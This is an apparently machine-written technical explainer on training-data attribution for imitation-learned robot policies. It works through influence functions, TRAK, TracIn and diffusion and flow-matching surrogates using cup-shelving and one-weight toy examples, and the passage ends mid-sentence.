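# Training-data attribution for tracing robot policy failures to demonstrations

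## What it means to say a demonstration caused a failure

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's behavior would change if some of its training data were removed, added or reweighted. In robotics, researchers apply it mainly to robots that learn by imitation. People perform a task many times by controlling the robot, and a learning algorithm fits a control program to the recordings. When the trained robot fails, for example by dropping something, researchers use attribution to try to identify the recordings that caused the failure. An engineer can then delete those recordings or record better ones. Knowing which recordings to fix matters because real-robot data is slow to collect, and every hour of it requires hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene.

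### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A demonstration is one recorded execution of a task, usually by a human operator who controls the robot remotely. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot data, describes these recordings as sensory observations, robot states and control actions. A demonstration is thus a sequence of state-action pairs, each containing what the robot sensed at one moment and the action taken then.

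The program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next is the policy. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each demonstrated state. With a dataset $D$ of $n$ demonstrations $\xi$, each $H$ steps long, it looks for the policy weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{\xi \in D}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in \xi} \ell(s,a;\pi_\theta),$$

where $\ell$ measures the gap between the policy's output in state $s$ and the operator's action $a$. The formula has no term for whether the task gets done. To find that out, engineers run the policy. One run is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed is the success rate. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, one of the main works on attribution for robot policies, give each rollout a return of +1 for success and −1 for failure, so a policy with success rate $p$ has an average return of $2p-1$.

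In an invented example, a robot puts cups on shelves. Operators A, B and C recorded 90, 70 and 40 demonstrations, 200 in all, and each ends with a cup standing on a shelf. A and B lift the cup high, keep it upright and lower it into place. C lifts it only a little, tilts it so that the base clears the shelf edge, and slides it in. Only C's method works on the bottom shelf, where the board above leaves no headroom. The trained policy succeeds in 80 of 100 rollouts, for an average return of 0.6. In most of the 20 failures, the robot lifts the cup only a little, as C did, but keeps it upright, as A and B did, so the base catches the shelf edge.

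When operators solve a task in different ways, simple regression tends to average their actions, so many current policies generate actions by other methods. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains, which lets it represent several valid ways of doing the task. Flow matching, a closely related method, learns a velocity field that carries noise to actions, usually in fewer steps. Both normally produce a short sequence of future actions at a time.

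A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It is built on a model already trained on web images and text. Its developers first pretrain it on a broad pool of robot data, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of demonstrations of the task at hand. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), the open model OpenVLA was pretrained on 970,000 episodes and Physical Intelligence's π0 on about 10,000 hours of data, while several works adapt a policy to a new task with about 50 demonstrations. If the cup robot runs on a fine-tuned VLA, its fault may come from the 200 cup demonstrations or from something the policy learned before fine-tuning.

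### Attribution as a counterfactual

To say that some demonstrations caused a failure is to make a claim about a policy that nobody has trained. Write $J(D)$ for the average return of a policy trained on dataset $D$, and let $S$ be the suspect demonstrations. Their effect on performance is

$$\Delta(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[J(D)] - \mathbb{E}\,[J(D \setminus S)],$$

the average return with them minus the average return without them, with the expectation taken over the randomness of training. A positive value means that including $S$ helps. Suppose that the engineers retrain without C's 40 demonstrations and the new policy succeeds in 88 of 100 rollouts. Its average return is 0.76, so the estimated effect of C's data is 0.6 − 0.76 = −0.16.

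*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this kind of retraining as the natural but compute-intensive ground truth for attribution. For the cup robot, testing each demonstration alone takes 200 training runs, and testing every possible group is infeasible. Attribution methods use less compute to estimate the answer and give each demonstration a number, its attribution score. Influence functions, for example, work from the trained policy without retraining, while datamodels fit a simple function that predicts performance from the chosen training subset.

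The word "counterfactual" has a weaker meaning here than in some theories of causation. *GUDA* (2026), a method for attributing the output of image generators to groups of training data, uses it operationally, for a comparison of models trained with and without a group, and makes no claim within a structural causal model. The same reading suits robots. The comparison shows what a different dataset would have produced, but leaves open why C's way of lifting a cup combines so badly with the others'.

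### Three questions in one sentence

"C's demonstrations caused the fall" can stand for three different questions, and the answers need not agree.

One question is which demonstrations shaped a particular action, such as the low lift just before the cup hit the edge. Agia and colleagues define the action influence of a training state-action pair as its estimated effect on the (log) probability that the policy assigns to one action in a rollout. They stress that this explains where an action came from, not whether the result was good. C's demonstrations would score equally high at the low lift in a failed rollout and in a successful one on the bottom shelf.

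Another question is which demonstrations raise or lower the success rate. Performance influence measures this by estimating one demonstration's effect on the policy's average return. That average depends on which tasks the robot is given. If half of all cups go on the bottom shelf, C's demonstrations may well raise the average while also causing every fall at the middle shelf. Deleting them would then make the robot worse overall.

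The remaining question is whether this particular failure would have happened without those demonstrations. In the cup example, the policy could copy low lifts only from C's data and upright ones only from A's and B's. Removing either group would probably have prevented the fall, so this test doesn't single out C's data as the cause. A diffusion policy also draws fresh noise in every rollout, so the unchanged policy might place the same cup correctly on a second attempt. The question therefore makes sense only as one about the probability of failure from that starting position.

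The counterfactual can also refer to different policies. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes what a newly trained model would do on average from what this specific model would have done with different data. Most attribution methods address the average. To address the specific model, *MAGIC* fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, so that only the weight given to each training example varies. An accident investigator usually wants to know about the specific model, while the average is enough for a team preparing its next training run.

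*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formalises the general point that an influence score has meaning only relative to a behaviour, an intervention on the data and a training process that turns the intervention into a new model. The test used a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough to compute the effects accurately. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing each one gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving each one more weight. The ranking after one further training step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking after complete re-optimisation. So two methods can disagree about C's demonstrations without either being wrong. A robot policy is far messier than that classifier, but the reasoning does not depend on the model's size.

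### Resemblance and effect

Finding the demonstrations that look most like a failure is different from finding the ones that caused it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which matches the content of an output to a source whether or not the model trained on that source, from contributive attribution, which looks for training sources that affected the output. A search by resemblance is corroborative, since it would return the same demonstrations for any robot that dropped a cup in the same way, whatever its training data.

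Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, show why resemblance can even point in the wrong direction. Consider a policy whose last layer is linear, and let its error on a state-action pair be the demonstrated action minus the predicted one. To first order, a training step on the pair $(s,a)$ reduces the loss on a target pair $(s_j,a_j)$ in proportion to

$$\kappa(s_j,s)\ \cos(e_j,e)\ \|e_j\|\,\|e\|.$$

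The factor $\kappa$ is the similarity of the two states as the policy represents them, $e_j$ and $e$ are the errors on the two pairs, and the cosine is positive when the errors point the same way. A resemblance search uses at most $\kappa$, so it ignores the cosine, which can flip the sign of the influence. Suppose the policy lifts the cup 2 cm when 5 cm would be right, an error of +3. C's demonstration at the same shelf looks almost identical, but C lifted 1 cm, an error of −1, so training on it pushes the prediction further from 5. A's demonstration, a 5 cm lift at a quite different shelf, looks less relevant but helps. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the same decomposition holds exactly only at the layer that reads the observation, with the errors backpropagated to that layer.

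Experiments on LIBERO-100, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, partly support the idea that a demonstration's usefulness depends on the policy it trains. Each method selected 450 of 4,500 demonstrations from other tasks to add to a few demonstrations of the target tasks. With the Octo-Small policy, all three resemblance-based methods did worse than random selection (27.2% to 30.5% success, against 30.9%). With SmolVLA, the same three methods did better than random. The margins are small, though, and two of the three methods that estimate effects by training also fell slightly below random with Octo-Small.

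"Failure attribution" has a second, unrelated use in robotics, where it means finding the step or module that went wrong. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, sort failed runs into unsuitable grasps, slipping grasps and faults in the motion that follows. To get training labels, they repeat the task several times with the same grasp. If most repetitions succeed, they treat the grasp as workable and attribute any failures to the later motion. For the cup robot, such a system would identify the lift as the fault, which could help the engineers choose which actions to trace, but it would not identify whose recordings taught the robot to lift that way.

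### Why the question is hard

All 200 demonstrations adjust the same weights, so no separate part of the trained policy holds C's habits for an engineer to inspect. The effect of one demonstration also depends on which others are in the dataset. For example, a tilting demonstration by C does no harm if all the other demonstrations tilt too.

Discarding failed recordings is not enough either, because successful demonstrations can also do harm. Engineers already train mostly on successes, and *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) warns that adding failed demonstrations can destabilise learning because they follow a different distribution of actions. Some recent VLAs do use failed episodes, each labelled by quality. Agia and colleagues studied datasets in which every demonstration completes its task. On a two-armed transport task, they found that part of the data lowered performance, while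 on another task, "Square", removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Jeong and colleagues added demonstrations of other tasks and found that the effect varied between policies. On their LIBERO-X benchmark, using all 2,114 of these demonstrations cut Octo-Small's success rate from 16.9% to 12.1% and raised SmolVLA's from 15.1% to 19.6%. Whether a demonstration is harmful therefore depends on the policy and the task, and nobody can determine it from the recording alone.

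Behaviour cloning reduces the error in individual actions, but whether a robot drops a cup depends on a whole sequence of them. A lift that is a few millimetres short leaves the gripper in a position that no operator ever recorded, where the next action is likely to be worse. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists such compounding errors among the things that undermine deployed robots. A demonstration can therefore reduce the average action error and still lower the success rate. For this reason, *ATHENA* (2026) scores demonstrations for VLAs with a method that targets performance over whole rollouts instead of step-by-step loss. A rollout also has no operator's action to compare with, so the usual attribution target, the error on a labelled test example, is missing.

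Finally, two training runs on identical data give different policies, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore study how a dataset changes the distribution of training outcomes. They find training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean. In robotics, such an example might be a demonstration that leaves the average success rate unchanged but makes an occasional training run much worse, which would matter to a safety engineer. When Jeong and colleagues trained Octo-Small on all the LIBERO-100 data with three different seeds, the success rate averaged 30.4% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. That standard deviation was larger than the gap between the average and the result of any selection method they tried.

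### What can carry the blame

Attribution can assign a score to anything that an engineer could leave out of training, from a single moment to an entire dataset. If each cup demonstration lasts ten seconds and the robot records 15 times a second, the choices look like this:

| Unit | In the cup example | A typical fault at this level |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pair | one of 30,000 recorded moments | a jerk or a faulty sensor reading |
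| Segment | the two seconds in which C slides a cup in | one bad phase in a good demonstration |
| Demonstration | one of the 200 recordings | a clumsy or unusual execution |
| Operator | C's 40 recordings | a habit that clashes with the others' |
| Dataset | all 200, or one source of pretraining data | wrong robot, wrong setting, too little variety |

Behaviour cloning trains on state-action pairs, so most methods score each pair and then add or average the scores over a demonstration, which is also the unit a person can watch and delete. Finer units make sense when the fault is confined to part of a demonstration. Ye and colleagues checked 10,208 hours of robot recordings frame by frame for sudden jumps, extreme values and disagreement between states and actions. They marked 135 hours for exclusion, far less than they would have lost by dropping every recording containing a bad frame. Developers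 of VLAs compare whole data sources, a much coarser unit. Kadam and Parsa summarise tests of π0.5, a successor to π0, in which data from other robots and environments mattered for work in unfamiliar homes, while web data had no statistically significant effect on overall task success.

Whether demonstrations appear to have caused a failure can depend on whether they are tested one at a time or as a group. The usual first-order approximation scores a group as the sum of its members' scores, but the effect of retraining without the whole group may not equal the sum of the effects of retraining without each member. If operator C's 40 demonstrations all teach the same low lift, removing any one leaves 39 others to teach it, and the robot keeps dropping cups. Each demonstration therefore looks harmless when tested alone, even though testing all 40 together would show that they contribute to the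 failure.

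## Influence functions applied to a single robot action

An influence function uses a derivative to estimate how a trained policy would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, which avoids retraining the policy with examples left out. Statisticians developed such diagnostics in the 1970s and 1980s to find the points that dominate a fitted regression, mostly on very small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. Robot researchers apply the same formula to the probability of a single action.

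### Reweighting one example

Write $z=(s,a)$ for one training state-action pair, $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the policy's loss on it, and $N$ for the number of pairs in all the demonstrations together. The trained weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

Now give one pair a small extra weight $w$ and imagine training again:

$$\hat\theta_w=\arg\min_\theta\ \big[L(\theta)+w\,\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

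Setting $w=0$ gives the existing policy. At $w=-1/N$, the extra term cancels the pair's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting the pair. If $1/N$ is small enough, the slope at $w=0$ can be used to estimate the effect of this deletion.

To find that slope, Koh and Liang use the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. The gradient, written $\nabla$, is a list with one entry for each policy weight, showing how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. At the new minimum,

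$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_w)+w\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta_w)=0.$$

Let $\Delta=\hat\theta_w-\hat\theta$ be the shift in the weights. Let $C$ be the Hessian of $L$ at $\hat\theta$, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight moves. (Most papers write it $H$.) Expanding around the old weights gives

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta)+w\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)+\big[C+w\,\nabla^2\ell(z;\hat\theta)\big]\Delta\approx 0.$$

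The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. For a tiny $w$, the second term in the square brackets hardly matters, and dropping it leaves

$$\Delta\approx -w\,C^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

The last step follows this shift to something an engineer cares about. Let $f(\theta)$ be any number computed from the policy, such as its loss on a test example. By the chain rule, the influence of the pair on $f$ is

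$$I(z)=\frac{df}{dw}\Big|_{w=0}=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta),$$

and deleting the pair changes $f$ by about $-I(z)/N$. If $f$ is a loss, a positive $I$ means that the pair makes the test prediction worse. To keep to the convention that positive scores help, one flips the sign.

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a fault they had planted in the training data of a simple classifier, which predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 young children, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 who had not, leaving 3 readmitted children out of 4, and the classifier then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients gave no clear hint of the cause, since 14 of the 127 input features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores for one misjudged child did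 point to the cause. The 4 training children scored 30 to 40 times as high in magnitude as any other patient, and the one who had not been readmitted counted as helpful while the other three counted as harmful. A robot engineer would like the same kind of answer about a dropped cup, but this classifier was simple enough to satisfy the derivation's assumptions.

### Why the Hessian is inverted

When a pair is deleted, the gradients of the remaining pairs no longer cancel, and the weights move until they do. The deleted pair's gradient gives the size of this imbalance, and the Hessian gives how much the imbalance changes for each unit that a weight moves. The distance a weight moves is therefore the gradient divided by the Hessian, much as the stretch of a spring is the pull divided by the stiffness. With many weights, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the Hessian matrix.

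Dividing by the curvature matters most for rare situations. Suppose a policy has one weight for the upper shelves and another for the bottom shelf, and 99 of its 100 training pairs come from the upper shelves. With a squared-error loss and inputs of size 1, the curvature is 0.99 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second. The same small change in gradient moves the bottom-shelf weight 99 times as far, because so little data constrains it.

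Koh and Liang removed the inverse Hessian from the influence formula for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image then appeared helpful, and every image with the other label harmful. With the full formula, many images with the same label were harmful. So the Hessian helps to separate an example's effect from its resemblance to the test case.

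### A policy with one weight

Take a policy that outputs the action $a=\theta s$, where the state $s$ is a single number, and train it with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta s-a)^2$ on four pairs: (1,1), (1,1), (2,2) and (2,0). The last one contradicts the rest. Three pairs fit $\theta=1$ perfectly, and the fourth says to do nothing in a state where another pair says to act. The least-squares solution is

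$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum s_i a_i}{\sum s_i^2}=\frac{1+1+4+0}{1+1+4+4}=0.6.$$

The gradient of the loss on one pair is $(\theta s-a)s$. For (2,0) at $\theta=0.6$ it is $(1.2-0)\times 2=2.4$. The Hessian is the average of $s^2$, so $C=10/4=2.5$. Deleting the pair means $w=-1/4$, and the formula predicts a shift of

$$\Delta\approx\tfrac14\times\frac{2.4}{2.5}=0.24,$$

which puts the new weight at 0.84. Retraining on the three remaining pairs gives $6/6=1.0$, so the true shift is 0.4. The influence function gets the direction right but only 60% of the distance.

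The missing part is the term that the derivation dropped. Deleting (2,0) takes away its pull on $\theta$, but also its contribution to the curvature. Without it, the bracket is $2.5-\tfrac14\times 4=1.5$ instead of 2.5, and $0.6/1.5$ gives exactly 0.4. The share of the total curvature that one pair supplies is its leverage, here $4/10=0.4$. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage repairs it: $0.24/0.6=0.4$. (It is a coincidence that the leverage equals the true shift.) The same correction works for each of the other pairs:

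| Deleted pair | Gradient at θ = 0.6 | Leverage | Estimated new θ | Retrained θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), either copy | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.556 |
| (2,2) | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.333 |
| (2,0) | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The estimate is nearly exact for the low-leverage pairs and poor for the others. It still ranks the pairs correctly, so an engineer can use it to decide which recordings to look at first, but not to predict how much the robot would improve.

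The leverages in a least-squares problem add up to the number of weights, which is one here (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1). If a model had one weight and 30,000 recorded moments, each moment would have almost no leverage. Robot policies have millions of weights or more, so a large dataset alone does not remove the problem.

### The assumptions a deep policy breaks

The derivation requires the trained weights to be at a minimum of the loss, the loss to be twice differentiable, and the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction. The four-pair policy meets all three conditions. Agia and colleagues state the same conditions when they derive their method for robots, but a deep policy violates each of them to some degree.

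Engineers normally stop training at a fixed budget, whether or not the gradient has reached zero. Agia and colleagues, for example, trained the diffusion policies for their real robot for 200,000 steps. Koh and Liang show that this does limited harm if the parameters are near a minimum. The formula then describes one corrective step taken after the reweighting, up to a constant that is the same for every training example and so does not affect their ranking. How close a large policy must be to a minimum has to be tested empirically.

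Many networks also contain units that switch on abruptly, which puts kinks in the loss. Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a simple classifier whose loss has such a kink. The scores badly overestimated the effect of deleting the most influential examples, because the second derivative does not reflect how close an example lies to the kink. When they used a slightly rounded loss to compute the scores, but not to train the classifier, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.95.

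The requirement that the Hessian be positive definite fails most clearly. A large network has directions in which the weights can move with almost no effect on the loss, and its Hessian can also have negative curvature. Zero curvature has no finite inverse, so the formula would predict an infinite shift along a flat direction. Negative curvature would reverse the sign of the predicted shift along that direction. Agia and colleagues do not argue that their policies satisfy the condition. They note that their approximations keep the formula usable, and then assume that it is well defined.

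Influence functions also implicitly assume that retraining would reach a minimum near the current one. A new run with a different random seed can reach a distant minimum, and the derivative does not capture that change.

### Approximations that make it computable

*ATHENA* reports that the policies Agia and colleagues studied have about 24 million weights. The full Hessian of such a policy has about 576 trillion entries, which would take up about 2,300 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid forming it by using products of the Hessian with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. A series of these products is enough to solve for $C^{-1}\nabla f$. That vector is the same for every training pair, so scoring each pair then takes one gradient and one dot product. However, the vector must be solved for again for each new test quantity, and a rollout contains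 hundreds of actions.

**Damping** handles the flat and negative directions by replacing $C$ with $C+\lambda I$. This adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, which penalizes large weight changes. In the four-pair example, $\lambda=0.5$ reduces the estimated shift from 0.24 to 0.20. With many weights, damping suppresses low-curvature directions the most, and these encode rare situations such as the bottom shelf. If $\lambda$ is very large, the Hessian no longer matters and the score depends only on how well the two gradients line up.

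**The Gauss-Newton matrix** is a substitute for the Hessian that is easier to build. The Hessian of a network's loss has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the policy's output, and the other from the curvature of the output as a function of the weights, multiplied by the remaining error. Gauss-Newton keeps only the first part, which is never negative but can be zero, so damping or some reduction in the number of dimensions is still needed. The four-pair policy's output is linear in $\theta$, so its Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian, 2.5.

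Papers use the name for slightly different matrices. The general formula in *ATHENA* builds the matrix from products of the loss gradients, which gives an average of 2.16 instead of 2.5 for the four pairs. A pair that the policy already fits perfectly has a zero gradient and adds nothing to this matrix, although it would still limit how much the weights change if another pair were deleted.

**Random projection** shrinks the gradients themselves. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK* (short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), begin by treating the network as a linear function of its weights near the trained solution. The gradient of the output then plays the role that $s$ plays in the one-weight policy. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix $P$ that cuts it from perhaps millions of numbers to a few thousand:

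$$\phi_i=P^{\top}\nabla f(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

Such a projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients with high probability, and the influence formula uses little else. If $\Phi$ is the table whose rows are the projected training gradients, the scores for a test example $z$ are

$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q.$$

The matrix to invert now has a few thousand rows instead of millions. The diagonal matrix $Q$ has one factor for each training example. For a classifier, that factor is one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so examples the model already gets right receive little weight.

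Park and colleagues take this from a standard formula for logistic regression that divides each score by one minus a leverage term. In their tests the division had little effect on the estimates, and they left it out. A TRAK-style score would therefore also give 0.84 for the four pairs. Whether the omission is harmless for a robot depends on how large the leverages are. Agia and colleagues project gradients to 4,000 dimensions. With the 30,000 recorded moments of the cup dataset, the leverages would average about 4,000/30,000, or 0.13, and the average score would be about 13% too small. Scores for unusual moments, which an investigator is likely to care about, would be further off.

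How far one can shrink the gradients is also an open question. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the method mathematically and finds that projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ cuts an example's influence on itself by a factor of order $k/d$. Scores between unrelated examples are smaller to begin with but shrink less, so if $k$ is too small, the related examples stop standing out and the ranking becomes unreliable. The safe size depends on $d$ divided by the squared strength of the signal in the data. *ATHENA* starts from a projection of 3.3 billion weights to 4,096 dimensions, which gives a $k/d$ of about one in 800,000. The theory rests on assumptions that a robot policy need not meet, so it doesn't prove that this projection fails, but it is a reason to test the projection size.

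TRAK also averages its estimates over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, because differences caused by the random seed do not come from the data. Finally, it sets small scores to zero, assuming that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction. Agia and colleagues used a single trained policy to save compute, since each extra policy requires another training run, but they say that averaging over more would probably make the scores more accurate.

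**Dropping the Hessian** is the cheapest option. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn that follows the training run itself. Suppose that one training step uses the pair $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$. The weights move by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$, and to first order the loss on a test pair $z'$ falls by $\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)$. Adding this up over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, gives

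$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t).$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ reduced the loss on $z'$. The method doesn't require inverting a matrix or training the model to a minimum of the loss. As the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the model over time, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of changing the training set. The same survey calls the ideal version of TracIn unrealistic because it assumes that each step uses a single example and plain gradient descent. Agia and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the VLA π0 with batches of 16 and AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using past gradients.

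The choice of checkpoints can also change the answer. Suppose the four-pair policy starts training at $\theta=0$. It then outputs 0 in every state, which matches the pair (2,0), so that pair's gradient is zero and a checkpoint taken at the start gives it no influence. At $\theta=0.6$, its gradient is the largest of the four. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the use of a few selected checkpoints as a possible source of error. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes another weakness, which is that outliers with very large gradients get scores that are too high. The inverse Hessian would dampen some of these scores.

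### The influence on one action

With no operator's action to serve as a label in a rollout, Agia and colleagues use the action that the robot actually took. If the robot took action $a'$ in state $s'$, the test quantity is $\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')$, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that action. Putting this in place of $f$ gives the action influence of a training pair $(s,a)$:

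$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'|s')^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta).$$

A positive value means that giving the training pair more weight would make the robot's action more probable. The formula uses only the policy, the demonstrations and the recorded rollout. Weighting these scores by the outcome of the run gives performance influence.

The four-pair policy needs some randomness before its actions have probabilities. Let it draw each action from a bell curve of standard deviation 1 centred on $\theta s$. In state 2 the centre is 1.2, and suppose that the robot happens to take the action 1.0. The gradient of the log-probability is $(1.0-1.2)\times 2=-0.4$, so the action influence of each training pair is $0.4/2.5=0.16$ times the pair's own gradient:

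- (2,0): +0.384
- (2,2): −0.256
- (1,1): −0.064 for each copy

The robot's action was slightly smaller than usual, and it is attributed to the training pair whose action is zero. The scores sum to zero, as they always do at an exact minimum of the training loss, because the training gradients cancel there. Action influences are therefore relative, showing which pairs support the action more than the rest of the data does.

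The estimate predicts that deleting (2,0) would change the log-probability by $-0.384/4=-0.096$, making the action about 9% less likely. Retraining moves the centre to 2.0 and changes the log-probability by −0.48, making the action 38% less likely. Leverage explains only part of the gap, since the linear prediction would be just −0.16 even with the correct shift of 0.4. The rest arises because the log-probability falls faster the further the centre moves from the action.

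The formula can also miss a demonstration's influence. If the robot had taken exactly the most probable action, 1.2, every score would have been zero, even though deleting (2,0) would lower that action's log-probability by 0.32. The scores capture only first-order effects, and a small shift of the centre barely changes the probability at the peak. For a policy that always takes its most probable action, the scores are zero in every state.

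### Diffusion and flow-matching policies

The log-probability of an action has a short formula for a Gaussian policy but not for a diffusion policy. In a diffusion policy, many noise paths can end in the same action, and the exact probability has to account for all of them.

What the policy does have is its training loss. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a demonstrated action, at a randomly chosen noise level $i$, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise that was added:

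$$\ell(s,a;\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,i}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_i,s,i)\big\|^2\Big],\qquad x_i=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon.$$

The constants $\bar\alpha_i$ set how much of the action survives at each noise level. The loss is closely related to a lower bound on the log-probability, so the obvious move is to put $-\ell$ in place of $\log\pi_\theta$. Agia and colleagues tried this and report that it worked poorly, because the training pairs with the highest scores rarely reflected the situation in the rollout. That is only a judgement by resemblance. Their stronger reasons come from research on diffusion models outside robotics. There, leave-one-out scores predicted the actual changes in a model's loss better when they came from a different function, which simply drops the true noise from the formula:

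$$\ell_{\text{square}}(s,a;\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,i}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_i,s,i)\big\|^2\Big].$$

This surrogate measures how large the network's output is around a given action. It does not measure how wrong the output is. Agia and colleagues use it on both sides of the formula:

$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\approx\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{square}}(s',a';\pi_\theta)^{\top}\,C_{\text{square}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{square}}(s,a;\pi_\theta),$$

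where $C_{\text{square}}$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average over all training pairs of the gradient of $\ell_{\text{square}}$ multiplied by its own transpose. They estimate each expectation from 64 random draws of noise and noise level, then project the gradients as in TRAK.

The surrogate also takes less computation, because it reduces the network's output to one number and so needs only one gradient per state-action pair. The paper cites a more accurate alternative that estimates how far the whole distribution of actions would move if the pair were left out, but the computation this takes grows with the size of the output. A policy that plans 50 steps ahead for a robot with 14-number commands has 700 outputs.

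With $\ell_{\text{square}}$, the training side of the formula no longer contains the policy's error. In the four-pair example, the nearest equivalent of this surrogate is $(\theta s)^2$, which does not depend on the demonstrated action. It would give (2,2) and (2,0) the same score, although one raises $\theta$ and the other lowers it. The problem is less severe in a real diffusion policy, because the demonstrated action enters the network through the noisy input $x_i$, so two different actions produce two different gradients. Still, the score is no longer the derivative from the first half of the derivation. Since training doesn't minimise $\ell_{\text{square}}$, its gradients also do not sum to zero over the training set. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and the ranking of the pairs is more trustworthy than the sign of any one score.

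Flow-matching policies such as π0 have the same difficulty, and *ATHENA* adapts the remedy to them. Here the velocity points from the action to the noise, along a straight line. With $t$ running from 0 to 1, the noisy action is $x_t=t\epsilon+(1-t)a$, the true velocity is $\epsilon-a$, and the training loss is

$$\ell_{\text{flow}}(s,a;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(x_t,s,t)-(\epsilon-a)\big\|^2\Big].$$

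The surrogate again drops the target and keeps the size of the network's output:

$$f_{\text{sf}}(s,a;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(x_t,s,t)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Unlike Agia and colleagues, *ATHENA* uses the surrogate only for the rollout and keeps the ordinary loss for the training pair:

$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta f_{\text{sf}}(s',a';\theta)^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{flow}}(s,a;\theta).$$

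This keeps the policy's error in the score, so a demonstration that pulls the velocity up and one that pulls it down can get opposite signs. Read literally, a positive value means that the training pair increases the predicted velocity around the robot's action, but the derivation doesn't show whether a larger velocity makes the action more or less probable. The formula also has a minus sign where that of Agia and colleagues has a plus, and the projected formula that *ATHENA* gives for computing the scores has no minus sign. Reversing the sign would rank the most helpful demonstrations as the most harmful, so anyone who implements the method should first check the sign on a demonstration whose effect they know from retraining.

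## From single actions to the outcome of a whole run

A high action influence means that a demonstration made the robot's action more likely, whether that action was good or bad. To find the demonstrations that made the robot fail, engineers have to connect these scores to how each run ended. Agia and colleagues do this by running the policy many times and recording which runs succeed. Engineers who have equations for how a machine moves can instead use them to trace the effect of each action through the rest of the run.

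### Why one action does not settle the outcome

A rollout has no correct actions to compare with, so engineers cannot tell from the actions alone which ones were at fault. Even if it had them, the size of an action error would be a poor guide to its cost, because errors compound in the way that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a known bound on the damage. Suppose that a run has $H$ steps, each worth up to one point, and that the policy departs from the expert's action with probability $\delta$ in each state. Its total then falls short of a deterministic expert's by at most about

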